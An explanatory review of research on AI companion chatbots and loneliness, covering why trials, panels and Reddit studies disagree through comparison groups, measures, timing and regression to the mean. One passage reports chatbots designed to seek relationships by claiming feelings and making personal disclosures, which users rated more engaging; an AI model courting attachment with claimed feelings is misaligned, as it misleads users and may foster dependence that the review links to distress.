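# Why studies of AI emotional support disagree, and how to reconcile their results

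## What the studies test and where their results conflict

Many people now talk to chatbots for company, but studies disagree about how this affects loneliness, the gap a person feels between the social contact they have and the contact they want. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that fifteen minutes with a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as fifteen minutes with another person. In a trial described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues found that two weeks of daily chats with a supportive bot did no more for students' loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that increased use of social chatbots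 predicted increased loneliness.

Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, co-wrote both the journal trial and the year-long study, so rival camps of researchers do not explain the split. The results also do not divide between experiments and surveys. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly picked French adults and asked them to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. They ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual, and they ate more dinners alone. The trial had 12,365 participants (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*), about forty times as many as Li's.

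### Three kinds of chatbot, and how many people use them

The word "chatbot" covers products with different purposes. An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional company. Examples include Replika and the personas on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. Companions often start conversations, and De Freitas and colleagues give "Are you mad at me?" as a typical opening. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, is built for many tasks, and some people also use it for emotional support. A mental health chatbot aims to reduce symptoms such as depression or anxiety, usually with techniques taken from therapy. In *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*, Wang, Li and colleagues tested one on Chinese university students. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and change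 unhelpful patterns of thought, so a chatbot that delivers it has a teaching goal that a companion lacks.

In practice these categories overlap. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 platforms that people use for company. It classed 16 as dedicated companions, although three of those were mental health or therapy chatbots and one was a robot. The other three platforms were general-purpose assistants. In the French trial, each participant chose their own tool. A headline about "AI companions" may therefore be based on people using ChatGPT.

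That matters because most emotional use seems to involve general-purpose assistants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults matched to the national census profile. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most turned to general-purpose AI (68%) and few to AI designed for companionship (5%).

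In the most recent large survey, the polling company Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, which means many of the companion users had one too. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) estimates that 27% of adult internet users in the United States make significant emotional or social use of AI.

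These figures depend heavily on the question asked. In Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of American teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, 33% used one for social interaction and relationships, and 13% used one every day. Three of these four surveys report a figure of 33%, but this is a coincidence because their questions covered different uses. The British question included emotional support from any AI, and the one for American teenagers included role-play and conversation practice.

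### Measuring loneliness

Loneliness differs from being alone. A student in a full dormitory can feel lonely, so researchers have to ask people how they feel. Most use some form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire whose short version has three items: lacking companionship, feeling left out, and feeling isolated from others. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, a trial registration by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), describes the usual scoring. People answer each item with "hardly ever", "some of the time" or "often", worth one to three points, for a total of 3 to 9. Other researchers ask a single question about feeling lonely or emotionally isolated. Fréget, Reshef and Senik did both, and separately counted meals alone and meetings with friends, which measure isolation rather than the feeling of loneliness.

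Even the same three items can yield different quantities. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, and their averages lay around 30 or 40 points, which a scale ending at 9 does not allow. To compare such results, researchers convert them into a standardised effect: a difference between averages, divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Among people who talked to the chatbot, average loneliness fell from 33.51 to 26.75 points, a drop of 6.76. The effect size, written *d*, was 0.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points:

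*d* = (33.51 − 26.75) / 27 ≈ 0.25

By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. But if the participants' scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 13.5, the same 6.76-point drop would have given a *d* of 0.5. This *d* also compares one group with itself 15 minutes earlier, whereas most trials compare two groups at the end. A second group is needed to estimate how much people would have changed anyway.

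Any such number is an estimate from a sample, and researchers report its uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user, by claiming feelings and making personal disclosures, with chatbots that avoided one. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.40 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 5.35 to 9.45. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. For helpfulness, the difference was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. This interval includes both zero and a gain of two points, so the result is consistent with no difference but doesn't rule out a small one.

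Small trials can miss real effects, so it is a serious mistake to read their "no significant effect" as "no effect", as people often do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant overall effect on social health and relationships among 183 people. Fréget and colleagues calculated that their far larger design would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. By the same calculation, 183 people in two equal groups would give that chance only for effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, unless repeated measurements made the estimate more precise. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.25.

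### What each design can show

In a single-session experiment, researchers randomly assign people to spend some minutes with a chatbot or on another activity, and ask how they feel before and after. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference afterwards is due to the activity. This is good evidence of how people feel within the next few minutes, but it doesn't show how they feel the following morning or whether a tenth conversation works like the first.

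Longer randomised trials also assign people by chance but follow them for weeks. The 183 people just mentioned spent ten minutes a day for 21 days with either a companion chatbot or, as the comparison group, text-based word games. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks, such as text or voice, and found that the assignment made no significant difference to loneliness. Because the trial compared ways of using a chatbot, its result is little evidence of how using one compares with not using one. Kirk and colleagues studied both repeated and single use. In their study, 2,028 people talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks, while 1,506 others had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

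Trials of this length have their own weaknesses. Participants may not use the AI as assigned, and this is hard to check. The French participants kept a private count of the days on which they complied, and the researchers never saw a conversation. Participants also know which group they are in, and being told to confide in an AI for a month may make them think harder about who else they could have called. Most importantly, the recruits did not seek out a companion, so a trial estimates the effect of being asked to use one, which may differ from the effect on people who choose to.

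Cross-sectional surveys question many users and non-users once, so they are useful for counting users but poorly suited to finding causes. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers said they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes their social lives, or whether something else explains both the AI use and the loneliness. The first possibility is an example of selection, in which people who choose to use a chatbot already differ from people who do not.

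A panel improves on this by questioning the same people repeatedly. Folk and Dunn surveyed their participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, so they could test whether a change in use came before a change in loneliness. Knowing the order helps, but it does not settle the cause, since a break-up or a lost job may first send a person to a chatbot and then deepen their loneliness over the following months. Participants also drop out. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, began with 1,182 users of Character.AI and had 439 left after about a year. If those who felt better stopped answering, the remaining sample would make users seem worse off than they were. Zhang and colleagues also linked heavier engagement with chatbots to less time with other people, but they took both figures from the second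 survey, so it is unknown which came first.

In the remaining design, researchers take people who already use a chatbot, ask a random half to stop, and see how they fare. The advantage is that it studies real users. Companies have unintentionally run cruder versions by shutting down a companion or altering its character. Do and colleagues collected 30 such events and found that posts on Reddit, a discussion site, showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression straight afterwards. But users did not lose access at random. Except where users lost their companion altogether, the researchers also included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, which made some rise in distress almost certain. Even a properly randomised version would be hard to interpret, because distress on stopping may mean that the chatbot was helping or that the user had come to depend on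 it, as coffee drinkers can get headaches when they quit.

### When the average hides the answer

Suppose that a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations in people who live alone and raises it by 0.2 in people who do not. The average effect will be zero in a trial with equal numbers of both, and a reduction of 0.1 in a trial where three quarters of the participants live alone. Both results would be correct. In this example, living alone is a moderator, a feature of the user, the product or the study that changes the size or direction of an effect. Wang and colleagues examined financial stress as a moderator. Dunn pointed to another possible moderator, noting that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that companions might do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults.

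When the true effect differs from one group or product to the next, statisticians call this variation heterogeneity, and they can estimate it when they pool many trials. Unlike chance variation, it doesn't shrink as samples get larger.

Two studies of AI emotional support may therefore disagree for any of these reasons:

- They compare the chatbot with different things, such as silence, a journal or a human stranger.
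- They measure different outcomes, or the same outcome after fifteen minutes and after a year.
- Their participants use the chatbot in different amounts, or the loneliest people use it most.
- They recruit different kinds of user.
- Their chatbots behave differently, for instance in how strongly they invite a bond.
- Their samples are too small to pin down a modest effect or to catch a rare and severe harm.
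- Journals and companies let some results reach the public more readily than others, and some researchers work for, or take money from, the firms whose products they test.

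## How the choice of comparison group changes the result

A chatbot's effect on loneliness is the difference between how lonely people are after using it and how lonely they would have been otherwise. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group. That group matters to the result as much as the chatbot does, but people often leave it out when they repeat a finding. Julian De Freitas, the Harvard Business School professor behind *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, wrote in the Greek newspaper To Vima that the best companion apps "really do work". His experiments support this claim when the apps are compared with some alternatives, but leave it doubtful for others.

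A study's estimand is the exact quantity it estimates. Its definition specifies the people, the product, what the product is compared with, the outcome, and when the outcome is measured. For example, a study might estimate the average difference in loneliness after two weeks between first-year students who text a supportive chatbot every day and those who write one sentence a day in a journal. Replacing the journal with a human texting partner changes the estimand and may change its true value, even though the students, the chatbot and the questionnaire stay the same.

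In a hypothetical study, new students use a chatbot for a month, and their average loneliness score falls from 30 points to 27. The effect of the chatbot is their change minus the change in the comparison group, so a negative number means the chatbot users did better than the comparison group.

| What the comparison group does | Its average loneliness | Effect of the chatbot | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
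| Carries on as usual through a hard first term | Rises from 30 to 32 | −3 − 2 = −5 | Benefit |
| Keeps a diary | Falls from 30 to 27 | −3 − (−3) = 0 | No effect |
| Has coffee with a classmate every week | Falls from 30 to 23 | −3 − (−7) = +4 | Loss |

The chatbot users go through the same month in every row. Even in the last row, the chatbot made nobody lonelier than they were at the start. Its users did worse only in comparison with coffee, which would have helped them more.

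### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Some studies have no comparison group. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) encouraged 176 students to chat at least three times a week for four weeks with Luda Lee, a social chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student. They measured the students' loneliness before, during and after. The average fell from 27.97 to 26.39 points, or about 6%, and social anxiety fell by about 8%. UNIST, a South Korean university, announced that regular conversations with the chatbot had reduced loneliness by an average of 15% and social anxiety by 18%, but the averages in the paper do not support those percentages.

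Even the smaller fall in loneliness is weak evidence of the chatbot's effect. Over the same four weeks, the students' positive feelings also fell, from 29.93 to 28.86 points. If we attribute the fall in loneliness to Luda on this evidence, we should also attribute the fall in positive feelings to it. Both might have happened anyway, since the study ran in September and October, when students are settling into a new term.

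Another possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. A loneliness score reflects a person's usual level plus whatever happened that week, such as a quarrel or a good party. A group that scores unusually high on a given day will include many people who are having a bad week. Most bad weeks pass, so the group's average drops even if nobody does anything about it. The expected size of the drop follows from a simple formula:

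expected second average = population average + *r* × (first average − population average)

Here *r* is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions. It would be 1 if everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if each score were pure luck. Kim and colleagues cite an average of 21.46 for Korean university students, 6.51 points below their volunteers' starting average. Their statistical model, which used starting loneliness and several other traits, explained 64% of the variation in final scores. Starting loneliness alone can explain no more than that, so *r* is at most 0.8, the square root of 0.64. With *r* at 0.8, the expected second average is 21.46 + 0.8 × 6.51 ≈ 26.67. The expected fall without a chatbot is therefore 1.3 points, compared with an observed fall of 1.58.

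This calculation assumes that the volunteers were ordinary students going through an unusually lonely period. If people who sign up for a chatbot study are lonelier all year round, their scores would return to a higher average, and regression would explain less of the change. A randomly assigned comparison group would make this assumption unnecessary, because its members would regress by the same amount. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacked such a group and recommend a randomised trial.

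Regression to the mean can also make a product appear to work best for those who need it most. De Freitas and colleagues reported that the loneliest people benefited most from their chatbot. A chatbot with no effect would produce the same pattern in before-and-after scores, so it is necessary to check whether equally lonely people in the comparison group improved less. Regression could also explain the decline in loneliness in a New York pilot programme, mentioned by Osmonbekov, in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot.

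### Comparing a chatbot with nothing

De Freitas and colleagues used several comparison groups. In April 2023, they recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to different ways of spending fifteen minutes. Some chatted with an AI companion that ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Others chatted with another participant, used YouTube, or sat alone with no device or pet.

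| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change | Effect of the chatbot compared with this activity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | |
| Another person | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | +0.4 (−6 to 7) |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | −3.7 (−8 to 1) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | −11.7 (−17 to −7) |

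The last column subtracts one change from another, as in the earlier example. Its approximate intervals are calculated from the averages and test statistics in the working paper. De Freitas and colleagues tested each group's loneliness only against its own starting level. They recruited 601 people and excluded 305 who failed comprehension checks, most of them on one confusing question, but the results held when they included those people.

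Chatbot users clearly fared better on loneliness than people who did nothing, but more than two fifths of the 11.7-point difference arose because the people who did nothing became lonelier. Few people who open a companion app would otherwise have spent the time as that group did, sitting in silence with their phones off.

In the French experiment, the comparison group doing "nothing" carried on with ordinary life, including their usual friends, meals and use of AI. Fréget and colleagues found that daily AI conversations increased loneliness compared with this group. One reason the results differ may be that De Freitas and colleagues told everyone in the 2023 experiment to avoid other social activity during the fifteen minutes, so the chatbot could not replace a phone call or a dinner, whereas in France it could. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might prolong rumination and leave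 someone "slightly less inclined to go out". This mechanism is a conjecture, though the extra dinners eaten alone are consistent with it. Therapy trials often use people on a waiting list as the comparison group, and these people know that help is coming.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which the 362 people in the comparison group only answered the loneliness questions once a day, which took under a minute and a half. Another 314 people spent fifteen minutes a day with a companion that ran on the newer GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. Their loneliness averaged 36.64 before a chat and 30.74 after it, a standardised effect of 0.20. After the chat, they were about five points less lonely than the comparison group, although the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against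 14%), but analyses that accounted for this gave similar results.

The comparison group also became less lonely. Its average fell by 1.42 points a day, compared with 0.92 in the chatbot group. Over the week, that group's drop came to about 8.5 points, more than the drop after a typical chat. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. If they had studied only the questionnaire group and compared it with its own first day, they could have concluded that questionnaires reduce loneliness. Kim and colleagues also gave their students the same questionnaire repeatedly, which may have caused part of the small fall in their loneliness.

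The faster fall in the comparison group also means the daily relief did not build into a growing advantage. De Freitas (2026) accepts in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions".

### Comparing a chatbot with another activity

A comparison group that spends the same time on something else gives a more demanding test, because the effects of anything the two activities share, such as a break from work or the feeling of taking part in a study, cancel out. In the 2023 experiment, the comparison group used YouTube, and according to the published paper's abstract, companions reduced loneliness more than YouTube did. The evidence for this in the working paper is weak. The fall in loneliness was significant in the chatbot group and just short of significant in the YouTube group, but this does not show that the two falls differed.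 The difference between them was 3.7 points, with an interval that includes zero.

A later experiment with 1,381 people is much stronger. De Freitas and colleagues instructed the same GPT-4 model to act as a caring companion, an assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional response, or a limited bot that could do only grammar, unit conversion and simple arithmetic. Fifteen minutes with the companion reduced loneliness by 8.73 points, compared with 2.10 for the assistant and no significant change for the limited bot. The companion's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations over the assistant and 0.50 over the limited bot. In a further experiment, 713 people answered the loneliness questions only after the chat, in case answering them beforehand had influenced the result. Loneliness was still lower with the companion than with the limited bot, by 0.40 standard deviations.

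The researchers think that companions work mainly by making people feel heard, meaning that someone seems to have listened with attention, empathy and respect. On a 100-point scale, users rated this feeling at 71 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot. The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by an intermediate factor. Feeling heard accounted for at least twice as much of the companion's advantage as users' ratings of how competently the chatbot conversed. Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbot, not how heard people felt. People also rated their loneliness and the chatbot in the same sitting, so someone who simply enjoyed the chat may have given favourable answers to both.

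The assistant in this experiment was also colder than most real ones. Its instructions were to avoid personal interaction and keep its answers formal and brief. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT usually respond to a sad message with some sympathy, so a companion's advantage over the chatbots most people use for support is probably smaller than 0.38.

Journaling is a useful comparison because it also involves putting one's feelings into words. De Freitas and colleagues report that talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did, and they conclude in their published abstract that self-disclosure and distraction alone do not explain the effect. In Li's trial, a chatbot did no better than a journal. Both results can be right, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness straight after a session, whereas Li compared students' loneliness before and after two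 weeks of daily use.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University used word games as the comparison activity in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Half the participants chatted with Replika, and the other half played Wordle, Connections and a small crossword on the *New York Times* app or website. Both groups typed alone, on platforms that offered something new every day and small rewards for coming back. Participants submitted screenshots to prove they had done the required ten minutes, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. Of the 183 people who began, 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships at any point in the three weeks.

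The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect than the word-game group on day 7, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was similar on day 14 and no longer significant by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise in the desire to connect with other people. But the questions asked whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so a high score could equally be a sign of unmet need, which a chatbot might satisfy. The result is also a difference between groups, so the word games may have reduced the desire for company instead of Replika increasing it.

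Guingrich and Graziano also compared the Replika users with one another. Those who most wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, for instance as conscious or able to feel. People who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. In the mediation analysis, seeing the chatbot as human-like accounted for 57% of the link between the initial desire for company and the reported impact. The impact measure included both help and harm, but a separate analysis found that people who saw Replika as more human-like mostly thought it had helped.

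People who saw Replika as human-like said it had helped them, but they scored no better or worse than other users on a broader questionnaire about social health. They may have noticed something the questionnaire missed, or they may have overestimated what Replika did for them. Random assignment can't settle which, because this analysis compares users with one another, and people who readily see a mind in a chatbot may differ from others in many ways.

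### Comparing a chatbot with a person

The most quoted result from De Freitas and colleagues is that their chatbot relieved loneliness as much as a person did. The person was a stranger from the same task website, communicating by text, and the two groups together had only 100 people. The interval in the table is consistent with the human partner being up to seven points better or six points worse, so the experiment did not show the two to be equal. The researchers told another group that the chatbot was human. Only 37% believed it, and loneliness among those 32 people fell by 9.87 points. Because the researchers selected only the people who believed the story, random assignment no longer protects the comparison between this apparently larger fall and the other results.

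In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a chatbot, text another first-year student, or write one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell only among the students who texted another student. Since it did not fall in the journal group, the chatbot's poor result cannot be due to comparing it with an unexpectedly helpful activity. However, students reported less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot than after journaling.

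Students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with either kind of partner, and Sam scored as more empathetic than the human partners in an analysis of the conversations, so lack of effort or warmth does not explain the result. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. This idea is reasonable, but the trial did not test it, because students were not assigned to give more or less support.

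The other student could also offer more than conversation, such as an invitation to a study group. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better* that about a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam. The human partner in the 2023 experiment, by contrast, was an anonymous stranger whom the participant had no obvious prospect of knowing afterward. This is partly why the two trials got different results on whether a chatbot matches "a person".

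De Freitas objected that the human pairs in Li's trial had brief face-to-face contact before they started texting, and that it was unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li seems to have answered the second objection in her interview, where she said that the team gave Sam a memory so that it could return to something like a barbecue a student had mentioned days before. The face-to-face contact remains a weakness. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, confirms that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory and notes that this may have helped them trust each other. A trial in which the pairs never met would show how much this contact mattered.

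Petrova also reports that most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so they had limited room to improve, though those with human partners evidently did. With roughly 100 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. An earlier version of the paper, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), described the chatbot's benefits as "smaller" than those of a human partner, not as absent. The published version rephrases the title's claim as a question, and its abstract offers only "initial evidence" that texting a peer "may be more effective". The researchers also told UBC that their study does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier.

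Human help does not always work better than a chatbot. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes research on severely lonely students in China. Loneliness fell more among those who used Replika than among those who relied on standard psychological support activities, as measured after one, three and five months. Such activities may involve much less personal contact than two weeks of daily texting with one other student.

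The most relevant comparison depends on who is deciding. A university could pair up its new students as easily as it could give them a chatbot, so Li's human partner is the right benchmark. For someone awake and upset at three in the morning, the realistic alternative may be YouTube or nothing. For someone who already talks to a chatbot every day, the alternative is to stop, which researchers tested in an experiment with ChatGPT users. Li advises lonely people to reach out to a classmate, a neighbour or a barista, but none of the trials described here asked a comparison group to contact people they already knew.

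## What is measured and when: short relief and lasting loneliness

An experiment with ChatGPT users shows that loneliness can fall without a significant change in mood. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, while their sense of social support rose by 0.10 and their in-person contact by 0.18. Their emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly. The experiment is weak evidence about AI companions because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

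### Outcomes that can move apart

Researchers who study AI emotional support measure at least eight different things, which headlines tend to merge into "loneliness" or "mental health".

| Outcome | What researchers ask or count |
|---|---|
| Mood after a chat | How pleasant people feel just before and just after it |
| Loneliness now | How lonely they feel at this moment |
| Lasting loneliness | How isolated or left out they have felt over weeks or months |
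| Social connection | Whether they generally feel close to other people |
| Symptoms | Signs of depression or anxiety |
| Time with people | Meetings, shared meals, hours of company |
| Dependence on the chatbot | Whether they struggle to do without it |
| Belief that it helps | Whether they think it has improved their life |

One product can raise some of these measures and lower others. A chatbot can make people less lonely by feeling like contact or by making them want less contact with others. In the second case, someone could see friends half as often and feel no lonelier, and a researcher who measured only loneliness would miss the change.

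A chatbot could also bring daily relief while loneliness slowly builds up. Suppose an evening chat lowers a woman's loneliness by six points until bedtime, but these chats replace evenings with friends, which raises her usual level by half a point a week. After 20 weeks, her usual level is ten points higher, but a researcher who measures her loneliness before and after a chat will still record six points of relief. She will probably also say that the chatbot helps, because she notices the relief every evening but not the slow increase.

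Use and emotional dependence can also have opposite associations with loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used conversational AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, but that among the users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The survey was done only once, so it is unknown whether the loneliness came before or after the use and dependence.

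### A year of surveys

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn looked for slow changes in loneliness. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart, and that 979 answered all four. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months. These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported any such use.

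Participants also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt over the same four months. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she would not expect chatbots to "reshape our whole self-image". In her view, social connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, whereas feelings of isolation change more easily.

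These findings come from a cross-lagged panel model, which in its simplest form has two equations:

later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use + error

later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness + error

The coefficient *b* shows whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness among people who were initially equally lonely, and *d* shows whether loneliness predicts later use among people who used chatbots equally. Both coefficients were positive for emotional isolation.

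The simple model treats everyone as fluctuating around the same average, although some people are lonelier than others year after year. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, explains this weakness well. Suppose half the population usually scores 3 for loneliness and half usually scores 7, but everyone's score varies, and we look only at people who score 5 today. If three quarters of the chatbot users among them are usually at 7 and are having a good spell, their expected next average is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6. If three quarters of the non-users are usually at 3 and are having a bad spell, their expected next average is 4. This is regression to the mean again, but towards a different mean in each group, so chatbot use predicts a two-point difference in later loneliness without having caused any of it.

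A newer version, the random-intercept model, estimates a separate average for each person, so it can test whether people feel lonelier than they usually do after using chatbots more than they usually do. Folk and Dunn write that increased use predicted increased loneliness. That is a claim about change within people, and only the newer model separates such change from stable differences between people.

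Even the newer model assumes that no other changing factor drives both chatbot use and loneliness. Folk and Dunn tested part of this assumption by asking about major life events, such as moving house, a break-up or becoming a parent. None of these predicted more chatbot use, so it is less likely that an event such as a break-up led people first to a chatbot and then to loneliness. A spell of depression or a gradual falling-out with friends could still produce the same pattern.

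The model also depends on the gap between surveys. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* reports on 753 Finnish adults who answered six surveys. When their internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither predicted the other six or twelve months later. Chatbots may work differently, but surveys four months apart could easily miss an effect that comes and goes within weeks.

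Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, meaning it did not test a prediction fixed in advance. They examined two measures in two directions, which gave four chances of a significant result. If there were no real links and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Three of the four links were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain the link from chatbot use to isolation.

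A study with a similar design seems to contradict Folk and Dunn's. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students in China three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. Feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness. But Hu asked how supported the students felt, whereas Folk and Dunn asked how often people used chatbots. Someone who chats every night but doesn't feel supported would score high in Folk and Dunn's surveys and low in Hu's, so both results could be right. Hu also used the simpler kind of model, so stable differences between students could also explain the result.

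### How much one question can measure

The link between chatbot use and later isolation relies on a single question, a kind of measure many psychologists distrust. In *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022) asked 411 people three different single questions about loneliness on three occasions, two weeks apart. They estimated a reliability above 0.70 for each question, which is respectable for a single question and means that more than 70% of the variation in answers reflected real differences rather than noise.

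However, a single question and a longer scale do not measure quite the same thing. Mund and colleagues cite earlier work in which temporary states accounted for about half the variation in single-question scores but only about a quarter in scores on a six-item scale. In *Screening for loneliness in representative population samples*, a single question correlated at 0.57 with a three-item scale, so the two can rank people quite differently.

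This partly supports Dunn's explanation, since a question that picks up passing states should detect a change that a stable scale misses. But the first equation adjusts for earlier loneliness to make chatbot users and non-users comparable, and a noisy measure makes that adjustment incomplete. If users were lonelier to begin with, some of that original difference will look like an effect of the chatbot. Also, as with the chatbot and YouTube, finding one significant result and one non-significant result does not establish that the two differ.

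### Loneliness in Reddit posts

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. The study examined 1,984 users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", comparing each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum. The three comparison groups were people who posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither.

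Yuan and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment, in which researchers imitate random assignment by finding similar people who did not get the treatment. They matched users on their activity, their vocabulary and signs of distress in their earlier posts, then subtracted the change in each of three comparison groups from the change among Replika users. Replika users wrote more about relationships, but relative to all three groups their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in the comparison groups.

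Calling the loneliness result an "increase" is slightly misleading, because loneliness language barely changed among Replika users (by 0.03) and fell in the comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). The matching may have contributed to this difference. If Replika users generally write more about loneliness than other people do, their matches in the other groups would often be people going through an unusually lonely year, who would tend to recover. Replika users' score for suicidal thoughts did rise, by 0.12, while the comparison groups' scores fell.

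It is also uncertain what these scores measure. A program labelled a post as lonely if its words resembled those in posts from a Reddit forum for lonely people, and it was right about 90% of the time in tests. Suppose 20 posts in every 1,000 express loneliness. A program with 90% accuracy would correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. Most flagged posts would be false alarms, and the number of false alarms would depend on what people were discussing.

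A post about loneliness can reflect the feeling itself, a new willingness to talk about it, or a new topic. This matters here because the "after" year includes posts in Replika forums and the "before" year, by definition, does not. Someone who asks in a forum whether Replika might help with loneliness may be no lonelier than a month earlier, when they didn't mention it. The first forum post is also a poor marker of when people started using Replika, because they may have used it happily for months and joined the forum only when something went wrong.

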